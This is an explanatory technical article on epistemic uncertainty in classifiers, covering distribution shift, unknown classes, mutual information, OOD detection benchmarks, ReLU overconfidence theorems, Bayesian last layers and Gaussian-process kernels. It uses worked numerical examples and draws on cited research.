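# Distribution shift and unknown classes as sources of model uncertainty

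## What model uncertainty is, and why unfamiliar inputs are expected to raise it

Model uncertainty, which most of the literature calls epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which model is right. It exists when the training data leave several models plausible, and more data of a suitable kind reduce it. It matters most when a system has to work in conditions its training data did not cover. For example, a driving system trained on daylight video may have to drive at night, or its camera may pick up an object that fits none of the system's classes, such as a mattress in the road.

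Epistemic uncertainty is usually expected to rise under both distribution shift and new classes. With new classes in particular, though, it sometimes stays low, and whether it does depends heavily on the model's inductive biases. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the architecture, prior assumptions, data augmentation, the optimiser or pretraining.

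### Coins, Swahili and night driving

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) introduce the subject in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* by asking how a coin will land and what the Swahili word "kichwa" means. The possible answers to both questions are "head" and "tail", and someone who knows no Swahili might put even odds on each. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but no amount of study would settle the toss. Uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric, which means that it remains for a given input however much data anyone collects, because several answers are possible. In image recognition, a photograph so blurred that it could show a car or a truck creates the same kind of uncertainty. Predictive uncertainty is the total uncertainty of a prediction, including both aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

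Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of a system's uncertainty may make no difference if the system must answer at once. The distinction matters when the system has other options, such as declining to answer or requesting labels for the inputs that would improve it most. Labels for photographs blurred beyond recognition would improve it very little.

Night driving and the mattress are both examples of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Darkness is a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs look different but the classes and their meaning stay the same, so the model can still label a pedestrian correctly. The mattress belongs to an unknown class, one that occurs in use but has no label in the training set, so any label the model chooses will be wrong.

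Researchers work on two tasks that are easy to confuse. Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs that come from a distribution other than the training distribution, even if their class is known. If a system was trained on daylight images that included pedestrians, an OOD detector should flag an image of a pedestrian at night, while an open-set recogniser should classify it as a pedestrian.

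### From one network to many

An image classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Softmax probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so none is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 10 and 5.4 give the leading class a probability of 0.99, and so do logits of −10 and −14.6, because the difference is 4.6 in both cases. The probabilities can therefore fail to show that there is little evidence for any class.

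A single network therefore provides probabilities but, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman put it, no information about the confidence in those probabilities. Its output can show that an image is ambiguous, but not that another network that fits the training data equally well would have given a different answer. Detecting such disagreement requires several models.

The Bayesian approach begins with a prior, a weighting of all the candidate models before any data arrive. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability which that model assigned to the training data, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior over models:

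p(model | data) ∝ p(model) × p(data | model)

A prediction is the average of all the models' predictions under these weights. Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a modern neural network, so practitioners use a handful of samples. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random settings and train separately on the same task. Dropout sampling takes less computation. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, and a user who leaves it on after training gets a slightly different network each time the same image passes through. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses five networks for the ensemble and ten passes for dropout, and gives every member equal weight, as is common. Some researchers regard a deep ensemble as an approximation to the Bayesian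 average, though its training uses no explicit posterior.

### Why the models should disagree on unfamiliar inputs

All the plausible models fit the training data, so they must roughly agree near it, but they need not agree elsewhere. Their predictions should therefore differ on inputs from regions the training data never covered, and this disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty.

This argument does not guarantee scatter far from the data. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) describes such scatter as something Bayesian methods aim for through a suitable choice of prior and approximation. It adds that for networks with tens of millions of parameters, it is hard to make that choice in a way that guarantees the result.

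How much the models disagree depends on which models were candidates. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with points on a plane and a learner that has to draw a rectangle around the positive examples. If the rectangle's sides must be parallel to the axes, all the rectangles that fit the training data agree on two of three new points, and only the third is uncertain. If the rectangle can be tilted, the same training data leave all three uncertain. The stricter assumption reduces uncertainty, but we can't tell from the training points alone whether it is justified.

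A network can have low uncertainty on an unfamiliar input because it ignores what makes the input different, which can help or harm the car's driving. A network whose architecture and training made it insensitive to overall brightness would correctly treat a pedestrian at night as familiar. A network that had come to rely on a few rough cues, such as a pale rectangular shape, might mistake the mattress for the side of a van.

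In the rectangle example, the right answer is among the candidates. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that learning methods normally assume this, and that quantifying uncertainty about the set of candidates itself does not seem practical. They imagine estimating a coin's bias from a run of tosses when someone may swap the coin, or when a new outcome, "invalid", may become possible. The uncertainty then becomes difficult, if not impossible, to assess. The same problem arises with an unknown class, which is also a new outcome.

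### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds of uncertainty in classification starts from Shannon entropy. For a set of class probabilities it is −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. It is zero when one class has all the probability and one bit when two classes share it evenly. For an ensemble, the following identity holds:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + mutual information

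The left side represents predictive uncertainty. The average entropy of the members represents the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that remains once a particular model is chosen. Mutual information is the rest of the entropy, which comes from disagreement among plausible models. It is also the information about the model that one would expect to gain by learning the true label, and it is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty in classification.

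Take an ensemble of two networks and two classes, car and truck.

| Members' probabilities (car/truck) | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.5 | 0.5/0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99/0.01 and 0.01/0.99 | 0.5/0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bit | 0.92 bit |
| 0.99/0.01 and 0.99/0.01 | 0.99/0.01 | 0.08 bit | 0.08 bit | 0 |

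When both networks give the two classes even odds, their predictions match, and all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, meaning that it is attributed to an ambiguous image. When each network gives nearly all of its probability to a different class, the averaged prediction is the same, so a user who saw only the average could not tell the two cases apart. Mutual information distinguishes them because it is zero in the first case and high in the second.

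If both networks in the ensemble assign 0.99 to car for an input that is neither a car nor a truck, total entropy is 0.08 bit and mutual information is zero. The prediction looks excellent by every measure in the table, but it is wrong. Mutual information is zero because it measures disagreement between the networks, and they agree. Other networks with the same architecture and training recipe may well make the same mistake, in which case adding more of them will not help. The caveat about inductive bias refers to this kind of unanimous error, which still needs to be explained.

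Mutual information can be small even when the members disagree. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other gives 0.3 and 0.7, they choose opposite classes, but the mutual information is only about 0.12 bit. It is also small for a coin whose bias is entirely unknown, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that averaging over the possible biases gives a probability of one half for heads, just as for a coin known to be fair. Mutual information does distinguish the two coins, since it is zero for the fair one. But for the unknown one it is only 0.28 bit out of a total uncertainty of 1 bit, so the decomposition counts most of what looks like ignorance as aleatoric uncertainty.

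### What the words should mean

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The argument is over what it measures, and over where unfamiliar inputs belong.

Malinin and Gales distinguish data uncertainty (aleatoric), model uncertainty (doubt about the parameters given the training data), and distributional uncertainty, which arises from a mismatch between the training and test distributions. They acknowledge that the Bayesian framework counts distributional uncertainty as part of model uncertainty, but they separate the two because detecting distributional uncertainty shows that someone should collect data from the new distribution.

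Malinin and Gales's Prior Network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of them. This distribution should be concentrated on probabilities that strongly favor one class for a clear image, concentrated on equal probabilities for the classes for an ambiguous image, and flat for an unfamiliar image. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the method detected unfamiliar inputs better than earlier methods. However, training requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, and the ones the model will actually encounter are by definition unknown. Malinin and Gales therefore propose using synthetic points or images from another dataset as stand-ins. It is an open question how well this training carries over to other unfamiliar inputs, such as a mattress.

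An undated blog post, *Distributional Uncertainty*, argues that uncertainty about unknown classes can be aleatoric or epistemic, depending on how the problem is set up. If a classifier has a fixed list of three classes, neither more data nor a better architecture will let it label a fourth class correctly. The error is irreducible, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the list gains a "void" class with some training examples, or the model can choose from an open vocabulary, the same uncertainty becomes reducible and therefore epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise hold that the distinction between the two kinds is not absolute and depends on the inputs, outputs and candidate models fixed in advance. For example, adding a feature to the inputs can separate classes that used to overlap, which removes aleatoric uncertainty but adds epistemic uncertainty because the larger problem needs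 more data.

So far, this disagreement is mostly about terminology, and it can be resolved by specifying what engineers may change. They can add both night footage and new classes, so it is reasonable to call both kinds of unfamiliarity epistemic.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further, arguing that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are each used for many distinct quantities, and that different papers have defined epistemic uncertainty through density, information or variance. It proposes starting from a decision and its loss, and defining uncertainty as the loss that a model's own beliefs predict for the best available action. With squared error this gives the variance, and with a logarithmic loss it gives the entropy. The reducible part is the expected fall in that quantity after more data, and it has a definite value only for a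 stated way of collecting the data. For example, another million hours of daylight video might not reduce the car's uncertainty about night scenes.

On this view, mutual information is only an estimate of the reducible uncertainty, and sometimes a bad one. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this with very simple models that were guaranteed to converge on the truth given enough data, training them on between 1 and 1,000 observations. With few observations, the estimate could be far from the eventual reduction in entropy, because a model trained on little data also simulates its future data badly. The gap closed as data accumulated. Mutual information still beat predictive entropy for choosing which examples to label next, even in set-ups where entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. They suggest this is because mutual information tracks how much the next observation will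 reduce uncertainty about the parameters, which is what matters when choosing one example at a time.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also consider misleading a widely repeated 2017 claim by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, that epistemic uncertainty increases for inputs outside the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. This rule doesn't follow from the definitions. Suppose every member of an ensemble confidently gives a mattress the same wrong label. If engineers then label a thousand mattresses, give them their own class and retrain, the ensemble becomes confidently right, but its entropy barely changes. No formula based on the predictions alone could have detected the original error, because the error lay in how the predictions related to the world. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that "Uncertainty alone is not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model," so predictions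 have to be checked against outside data.

### Scoring an uncertainty measure

Nobody can observe the true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction, so, as Wang and colleagues explain, researchers judge an uncertainty measure by how useful it is in another task. A common choice is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in which researchers mix familiar test images with images from elsewhere, compute an uncertainty score for each one and check whether the scores separate the two groups. They usually summarise the result with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

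Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, ran this test with networks trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images came from three sources, a dataset with 100 other classes, photographs of places and pictures of house numbers. Mutual information reached an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.87, depending on the images and on whether the models came from an ensemble, dropout or a third approximation. It had a higher AUROC than two alternative measures in all nine combinations. Even at 0.87, the familiar image gets the higher uncertainty score in about one in eight pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image.

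Wang and colleagues got a different ranking. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, averaged over six kinds of model, mutual information came last of six measures with 0.77. The generalised Hartley measure, which uses the range of probabilities that the members span for each class, came first with 0.83. The rankings differ partly because Hofman and colleagues did not test that measure. But both papers tested, under different names, the variance of the members' probabilities summed over classes. On this same pair of datasets, it finished just behind mutual information in one paper and just ahead in the other, by less than 0.01 each time. Differences this small do not deserve much weight.

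Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. Of all the predictions made with 90 percent confidence, 90 percent should be right. Single mistakes are weak evidence about calibration. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that an image network misread with 83 and 88 percent confidence, but a perfectly calibrated network would regularly make such mistakes. A calibrated classifier can also have a poor AUROC. If it reported its average accuracy as its confidence for every input, it would be calibrated on average, but its confidence would not help distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A classifier that must choose from its list of known classes cannot be calibrated on unknown classes, because every answer is wrong but its confidence can't fall to zero. With ten classes, the top softmax probability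 is always at least 0.1.

OOD detection is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, and sometimes a poor one. Epistemic uncertainty depends on which models remain plausible, while whether an input is OOD depends only on the input and the training distribution. Hofman and colleagues warn that an AUROC reflects both the quality of the uncertainty measure and the particular kind of shift in the test, and they mention critics who think OOD detection addresses the wrong question. In a test of day against night images, an ensemble that recognised pedestrians equally well in both, and whose members agreed equally closely, would score near 0.5, as a useless detector would. An ensemble whose members disagreed much more on the night images would score far higher.

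## What mathematics says about inputs far from the training data

In very simple models, one can calculate exactly how much the plausible versions of the model disagree on an unfamiliar input. Their disagreement grows only in directions that neither the training data nor the prior constrains. Theoretical results for neural networks are less clear-cut.

### One weight for brightness

Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car in front as a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of the image. One feature, x, is the image's brightness relative to the daylight average, and its weight is w. The prior for w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the labels contain noise with variance 1. The training set has 1,000 daylight images, each 0.1 above or below average brightness, and brightness varies independently of the other features.

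In Bayesian linear regression, precisions (one divided by the variance) add up. The prior supplies a precision of 1 and each image supplies 0.1² = 0.01, so

posterior variance of w = 1 / (1 + 1,000 × 0.1²) = 1/11

Uncertainty about w adds x²/11 to the variance of a prediction. By day this is about 0.0009, negligible next to the noise. At a night value of x = −5 it is 25/11, or about 2.3, more than twice the noise variance. People hope that epistemic uncertainty will behave this way.

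How much variance brightness adds at night depends on how much brightness varied in training. If every daylight image had exactly average brightness, the data would contain no information about w, its variance would stay at 1, and brightness would add 25 at night. With a million daylight images whose brightness varies as before, it would add only 0.0025, even though none of them shows a night scene. The model treats the effect of brightness as a straight line from noon to midnight, so enough daylight data will determine the whole line. If the true effect bends after dusk, the model's predictions at night will be wrong, and more daylight data will reduce their variance without correcting the error.

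A narrow prior can also keep the variance small in a direction that the training data barely cover. If the prior variance of w is 0.0001 instead of 1, brightness adds only about 0.0025 to the variance at night, even with just the original 1,000 images. Removing brightness from the features is the extreme case, and brightness then adds nothing at any hour. That is correct only if the label does not depend on brightness once the other features are given. Otherwise, the night predictions may be badly wrong, and the variance will not reflect this.

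A direction can also be a combination of features. Suppose the sky and the road are equally bright in every daylight image. The data then determine the sum of the two brightness weights but contain no information about their difference. If each weight has prior variance 1, the difference keeps its prior variance of 2 however many images the engineers collect. Under headlights the road may be bright while the sky is black, and the prediction depends on that difference even if neither brightness value is unusual on its own.

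Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove a similar result for the first layer of a neural network. If an input is zero in every training example, and the prior for its weight is independent of the other weights, that weight's posterior equals its prior. The corner pixels of the MNIST digits, which are always black, are an example. A Bayesian average gives these pixels random weights drawn from the prior. Ordinary training produces a point estimate, a single setting of the weights, and its regularisation pulls unused weights to zero, so the corner pixels don't affect the network's output.

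When noise lights up the corners of an image, a model does better to ignore them. Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian averages lost accuracy on many corrupted images because they did not ignore such pixels. But if lit corners did mean something, ignoring them would be a mistake. We can't tell from the training images which is the case, because the corners are dark in all of them.

Recent theory generalises the brightness calculation. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives an approximation for the mutual information of a classifier trained on a large number n of examples:

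mutual information ≈ (1/2n) Σ_k (g_kᵀ F⁻¹ g_k) / p_k

Here p_k is the probability of class k, and g_k is the rate at which that probability changes with each parameter. F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a typical training example constrains each direction in parameter space. An input therefore has high mutual information if its prediction depends on parameters that the training data constrain weakly. In the brightness example, g corresponds to x and F to 0.01.

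The formula requires F to have an inverse, so the data must constrain every direction in parameter space at least a little. This fails for networks with more parameters than their data can determine. Miani's thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) builds a posterior for such networks. It gives zero variance to parameter changes that alter the network's outputs on the training data, and a variance of one to those that do not. Miani reports state-of-the-art OOD detection with it on large models. The posterior will still show no uncertainty about a night image if none of the changes with a variance of one alters the network's prediction for that image.

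### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

In classification, a point estimate can become more confident as the input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction for ReLU networks, a very common type. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The theorem covers networks built from ReLUs, linear operations such as convolutions, and average or max pooling.

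As long as no ReLU switches on or off, a ReLU network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Each region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Now take an input x and multiply it by an ever larger number α, so that it travels outwards along a straight line from the origin. The line can't leave a region and come back to it later, because the region is convex. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is

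z_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants for that region. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class, and its lead grows in proportion to α. The softmax probability of that class therefore tends to 1. In a two-class problem with a lead of 0.5α, the confidence is 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20.

The proof requires that no two classes have the same v_k in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. They also point out that rescaling the logits afterwards does not help. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all logits by a constant, but the largest logit's lead over the others still grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence inputs fails too, because the network's confidence is high on inputs far from the training data.

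To measure how far an input must be from the training data to produce high confidence, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9 percent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, the house-number dataset. They then trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on the most misleading variations of them. The median rose to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. This training can greatly increase the factor needed to reach high confidence, at least on some datasets, but the theorem still applies.

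*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that researchers often overstate the scope of such results. The theorem is about which functions ReLU networks can represent. A related result by Xu and colleagues, that ReLU networks approach linear functions along any line from the origin, relies on an analysis of what gradient descent converges to. The two results agree, but neither applies to neural networks in general.

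### Being Bayesian about the last layer

Averaging over several weights can prevent the confidence from reaching 1. Take a classifier with one positive feature x and one weight w, which gives the first of two classes the probability

sigmoid(wx) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wx))

If the posterior for w is normal with mean 2 and variance 1, a point estimate uses w = 2, so its confidence tends to 1 as x grows. The Bayesian prediction averages over all values of w. As x grows, the predicted probability tends to 1 for every positive w and to 0 for every negative w, so the average tends to the probability that w is positive, about 0.977.

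| x | Confidence with w = 2 | Confidence of the Bayesian average | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.62 bit | 0.08 bit |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.97 | 0.20 bit | 0.13 bit |
| towards infinity | towards 1 | towards 0.977 | towards 0.16 bit | towards 0.16 bit |

The Bayesian average stays below 1 but becomes more confident as x grows. Total entropy falls while mutual information rises, so the two scores would rank these inputs in opposite orders. Mutual information ends at only 0.16 bit, because nearly all the plausible weights are positive and predict the same class. In an ensemble of five independent draws of w, all five would be positive about 89 percent of the time, and the ensemble would then have almost no mutual information far from the data.

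Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove a general version. They keep all layers but the last fixed, so that the network computes a fixed set of features, and they put a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ on the last layer's weights. For two classes, and with a standard approximation to the average of a sigmoid, the confidence far from the data has the limit

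confidence ≤ sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √(π/8 × λ_min) )

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean vector and λ_min is the variance in the direction in which the weights are least uncertain. With the single weight above, the formula gives 0.960. The exact value is 0.977, and the gap comes from the approximation.

Whether this limit is useful depends on λ_min. If the mean has length 2 but the data have reduced the smallest variance to 0.01, the bound differs from 1 by only about 10⁻¹⁴, so it holds but rules out almost nothing. As in the brightness example, large amounts of ordinary training data can narrow the posterior enough to cause this.

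Kristiadi and colleagues tested the idea with a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of a trained network. In two-class tasks, they used noise images multiplied by 100 as the distant inputs. For networks trained on a pair of hard-to-distinguish MNIST digits, mean confidence on this noise was 100 percent with the point estimate and 67.5 percent with the Bayesian last layer. For a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the figures were 98.9 and 50.6 percent.

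The method that brought this improvement also lowered mean confidence on ordinary MNIST digits from 99.9 to 79.4 percent, although it does not move the boundary between the two classes. Scaled noise was also a fairly easy test, because Kristiadi and colleagues had chosen the prior variance using uniform noise as an example of unfamiliar input.

The theorem does not cover more than two classes. Experiments with ten classes gave mixed results, so "fixes" in the paper's title is too strong for the last-layer method. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 98.7 to 17.4 percent, close to the 10 percent of a uniform guess. But on MNIST it was still 99.9 percent confident, with an AUROC of about 0.10, which means it was usually more confident on the noise than on the digits. A Bayesian approximation over all layers, which takes more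 computation, lowered the confidence to 55.6 percent.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, addresses the remaining overconfidence. In a Bayesian ReLU network with finitely many features, the variance of the output grows with the square of the distance from the data. Its standard deviation and the average logit both grow in proportion to distance, so the ratio between them settles at a constant, which determines the final confidence. Adding infinitely many ReLU features in a particular way makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the average logit, so the ratio tends to zero and the confidence approaches one half. According to Kristiadi and colleagues, engineers can add these features to a trained network with little extra computation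 and without affecting its predictions near the data.

### Kernels that measure distance

A Gaussian process offers a different route. It is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at any two inputs are correlated before training. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on distance:

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2l² )

Here l is a length scale that sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. For an input many length scales from every training point, all the correlations are practically zero, so the training data have practically no effect on the prediction. The mean function value returns to its prior value of zero, and the variance also returns to its prior value. Positive and negative function values are then equally likely, so if a sigmoid turns them into probabilities, the average probability is 0.5.

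*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) found the same contrast on simple two-dimensional data. Away from the training points, every fully connected ReLU network in the comparison gave extreme probabilities, while nonparametric Bayesian models, whose complexity can grow with the data, stayed around 0.5. Hein and colleagues also proved that RBF networks, which add up bumps centred on the training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from those points. So not all classifiers become confident far from their training data.

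Even here, mutual information may not reveal the change. If the prior variance of the function is 1, a distant input has a total entropy of 1 bit but mutual information of only about 0.14 bit, slightly less than in the one-weight example, where the classifier was 97.7 percent confident. A prior variance of 25 raises the mutual information to about 0.65 bit. The total entropy stays at 1 bit because the average predicted probability is 0.5 in both cases, so the scale of the prior alone determines how much of the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

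A Bayesian neural network with suitably scaled random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. The architecture and the prior on the weights then determine the kernel, and researchers can calculate the posterior exactly. If Bayesian uncertainty in that limit fails to flag unfamiliar inputs, approximate inference cannot be the cause.

*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) questions the common assumption that they are. Its example is a model with just two candidate functions, which differ at every input. Once the data have shown which one is right, no uncertainty remains anywhere, including at inputs unlike any in the training set. Uncertainty therefore cannot be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, even though Bayesian inference has worked perfectly.

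Real networks have far more candidates, so we need to know what their priors are like. With an RBF kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere, and each training point reduces it only nearby, so the remaining uncertainty is roughly the inverse of the training data's density. The kernel of a wide ReLU network has neither property. Its prior variance grows with the length of the input vector, and in Henning and colleagues' plots, the kernel's values did not follow the distance between inputs.

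Henning and colleagues illustrated the consequences with 50 training points on two concentric rings. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in the hole at the centre and in the gap between the rings. Wide ReLU networks did not, and neither did finite ones, whose posterior they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. A finite network built from RBF units behaved much like the RBF kernel. They acknowledge that testing only regression problems with two inputs is a limitation, but the results show that ReLU networks can have low uncertainty in a gap surrounded by data.

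This is compatible with Kristiadi and colleagues' result, which concerns confidence at extreme distances, not in gaps. Infinite width does not by itself give maximal uncertainty at those distances either. With the kernel that Henning and colleagues use for ReLU networks, the prior variance grows with the square of the distance, as in a finite network. The cubic growth comes from a different choice of prior.

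D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, extended the argument to images. They trained infinitely wide ReLU networks to tell apart pairs of MNIST digits, using 1,000 images per pair. In one comparison, a picture of clothing had much lower uncertainty than a digit of the kind the network had learned. These were the least uncertain clothing image and the most uncertain digit, so the comparison shows only that the uncertainties of the two groups overlap. Their finding that the points of lowest uncertainty were not always digits is stronger evidence.

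### When a better prior detects less

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that a prior that improves predictions can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. They fit two Gaussian processes to data that follow a repeating wave, one with an RBF kernel and one with a periodic kernel. The periodic model predicted held-out points better, with a mean squared error of 0.014 against 0.029 for the RBF model. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the training data, because the periodic kernel extends the wave indefinitely.

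This confidence is justified if the wave continues, and a warning would then be a false alarm, but if the wave stops at the edge of the data, the model is confidently wrong. The same holds for a driving system that ignores brightness. The trade-off is real for someone who wants to detect every input from outside the training distribution. It is much weaker for someone who only wants to know which predictions are likely to be wrong, because that depends on whether the model's assumption is true.

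Researchers can try to make a network behave like an RBF Gaussian process by choosing a prior on its weights that produces the desired functions. The methods D'Angelo and Henning describe for doing this need a list or region of inputs on which to enforce the behaviour, and choosing those inputs raises the same difficulty as choosing stand-in images for a Prior Network.

Nobody can sample everything outside a training distribution, so one proposal is to draw inputs for which the model's uncertainty is low and check whether they look like the training data. If they don't, the model's uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate whether an input is familiar.

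Some evidence favors Bayesian networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four deterministic ones on networks trained with at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the Bayesian scores outperformed their deterministic counterparts. This is consistent with Henning and colleagues, who deny that Bayesian inference inherently detects unfamiliar inputs but don't claim that it never helps. It would also be expected to help most with small training sets, because less data leaves more of the weights' prior variance.

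### Infinity and pixel distance

The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns inputs that grow without limit. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so, as they note, the theorem does not directly apply to images. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, dimming a scene multiplies them by a number below 1. As night falls, the image therefore moves towards the origin, which is the opposite direction from the one in the proof, and becomes completely black after a finite distance.

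The construction in the proof can still produce high confidence on noise when pixel values stay within the permitted range. When Hein and colleagues forced every pixel of their magnified noise images back between 0 and 1, the ordinarily trained networks were more than 95 percent confident on at least 98.7 percent of the images. But the researchers had altered these images to raise confidence. On the original noise, the MNIST network's mean confidence was 46 percent, compared with 99 percent on digits.

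*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which in a balanced classification problem means equal probabilities for all classes. This tendency is not guaranteed, but it shows that confidence can fall at moderate distances even in networks that the theorem covers.

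The distance between two inputs is a poor measure of how much their meaning differs. Darkening every pixel of a 100-by-100 grey image of a road by 0.3 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 30. Adding a small mattress to the original image, which changes a 10-by-10 patch by 0.5 per pixel, moves it only 5. An RBF kernel on raw pixels would therefore rate the darker road as much less similar to the original than the road with the mattress, although only the mattress calls for a different label.

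It is unclear which images should count as out of distribution. Henning and colleagues note that photographs may occupy a thin surface within the space of possible pixel values, and that a little noise probably moves an image off this surface without making it unfamiliar in any useful sense. D'Angelo and Henning add that the link between RBF uncertainty and data density probably weakens badly as the number of input dimensions grows.

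An alternative is to measure how familiar an input is from the features a network computes for it. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a theorem of this kind from an earlier model, NatPN. A density model assigns each input a quantity of evidence based on how common its features are in the training data. If the network's linear map in each region has independent rows, the features keep changing as the input moves away, and the evidence tends to zero along almost every line to infinity. The guarantee again concerns infinite distance. A real mattress is only a finite distance away, and its features may hardly differ from those of an ordinary van, in which case the density model would assign it plenty of evidence. Distance-preserving architectures are designed to prevent this.

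## What mathematics says about classes missing from the training data

A classifier can make a confident mistake on an input from an unknown class even when the input lies close to the training data. If it was trained only on cats and dogs, it has to assign a horse to one of those two classes, and training it on more pictures of cats and dogs may only raise its confidence in the wrong answer.

### Why "none of these" gets no probability

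Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the K known labels, a restriction that Sun and Dong (2023), in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, call a closed-set assumption. It helps to write the probability that an image shows a dog as a product:

p(dog | image) = p(known class | image) × p(dog | image, known class)

The network estimates only the second factor. If that factor is 0.99 and the first is 0.02, the image has about a 2 percent chance of showing a dog, but the network still outputs 0.99.

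By Bayes' rule, the first factor depends on how common such images are among the known classes, how common they are among unknown classes, and how often unknown classes appear. A training set of cats and dogs contains information only about how common such images are among the known classes.

Suppose that all the plausible models distinguish cats from dogs by muzzle length. A horse has a long muzzle, so every model gives "dog" a probability of 0.99. This is another unanimous error, with zero mutual information. The training data was enough to determine the boundary between short and long muzzles, which is all that the models learned.

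Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier. They distinguish label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known label is correct, from OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. The horse has low label uncertainty and should have high OOD uncertainty. The reverse is true of a small, flat-faced dog that looks like a cat.

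A model can represent ignorance without a "none of these" label. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outputs a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions over the K labels. The method counts the training images with features similar to the input's, weighting each by its similarity, and the set widens as this count e falls. If all the similar images are dogs and the cut-off for plausibility is 0.1, the set contains every distribution that gives "dog" a probability of at least 0.1^(1/e). The probability of "dog" then ranges from 0.977 to 1 when e is 100, and from 0.1 to 1 when e is 1.

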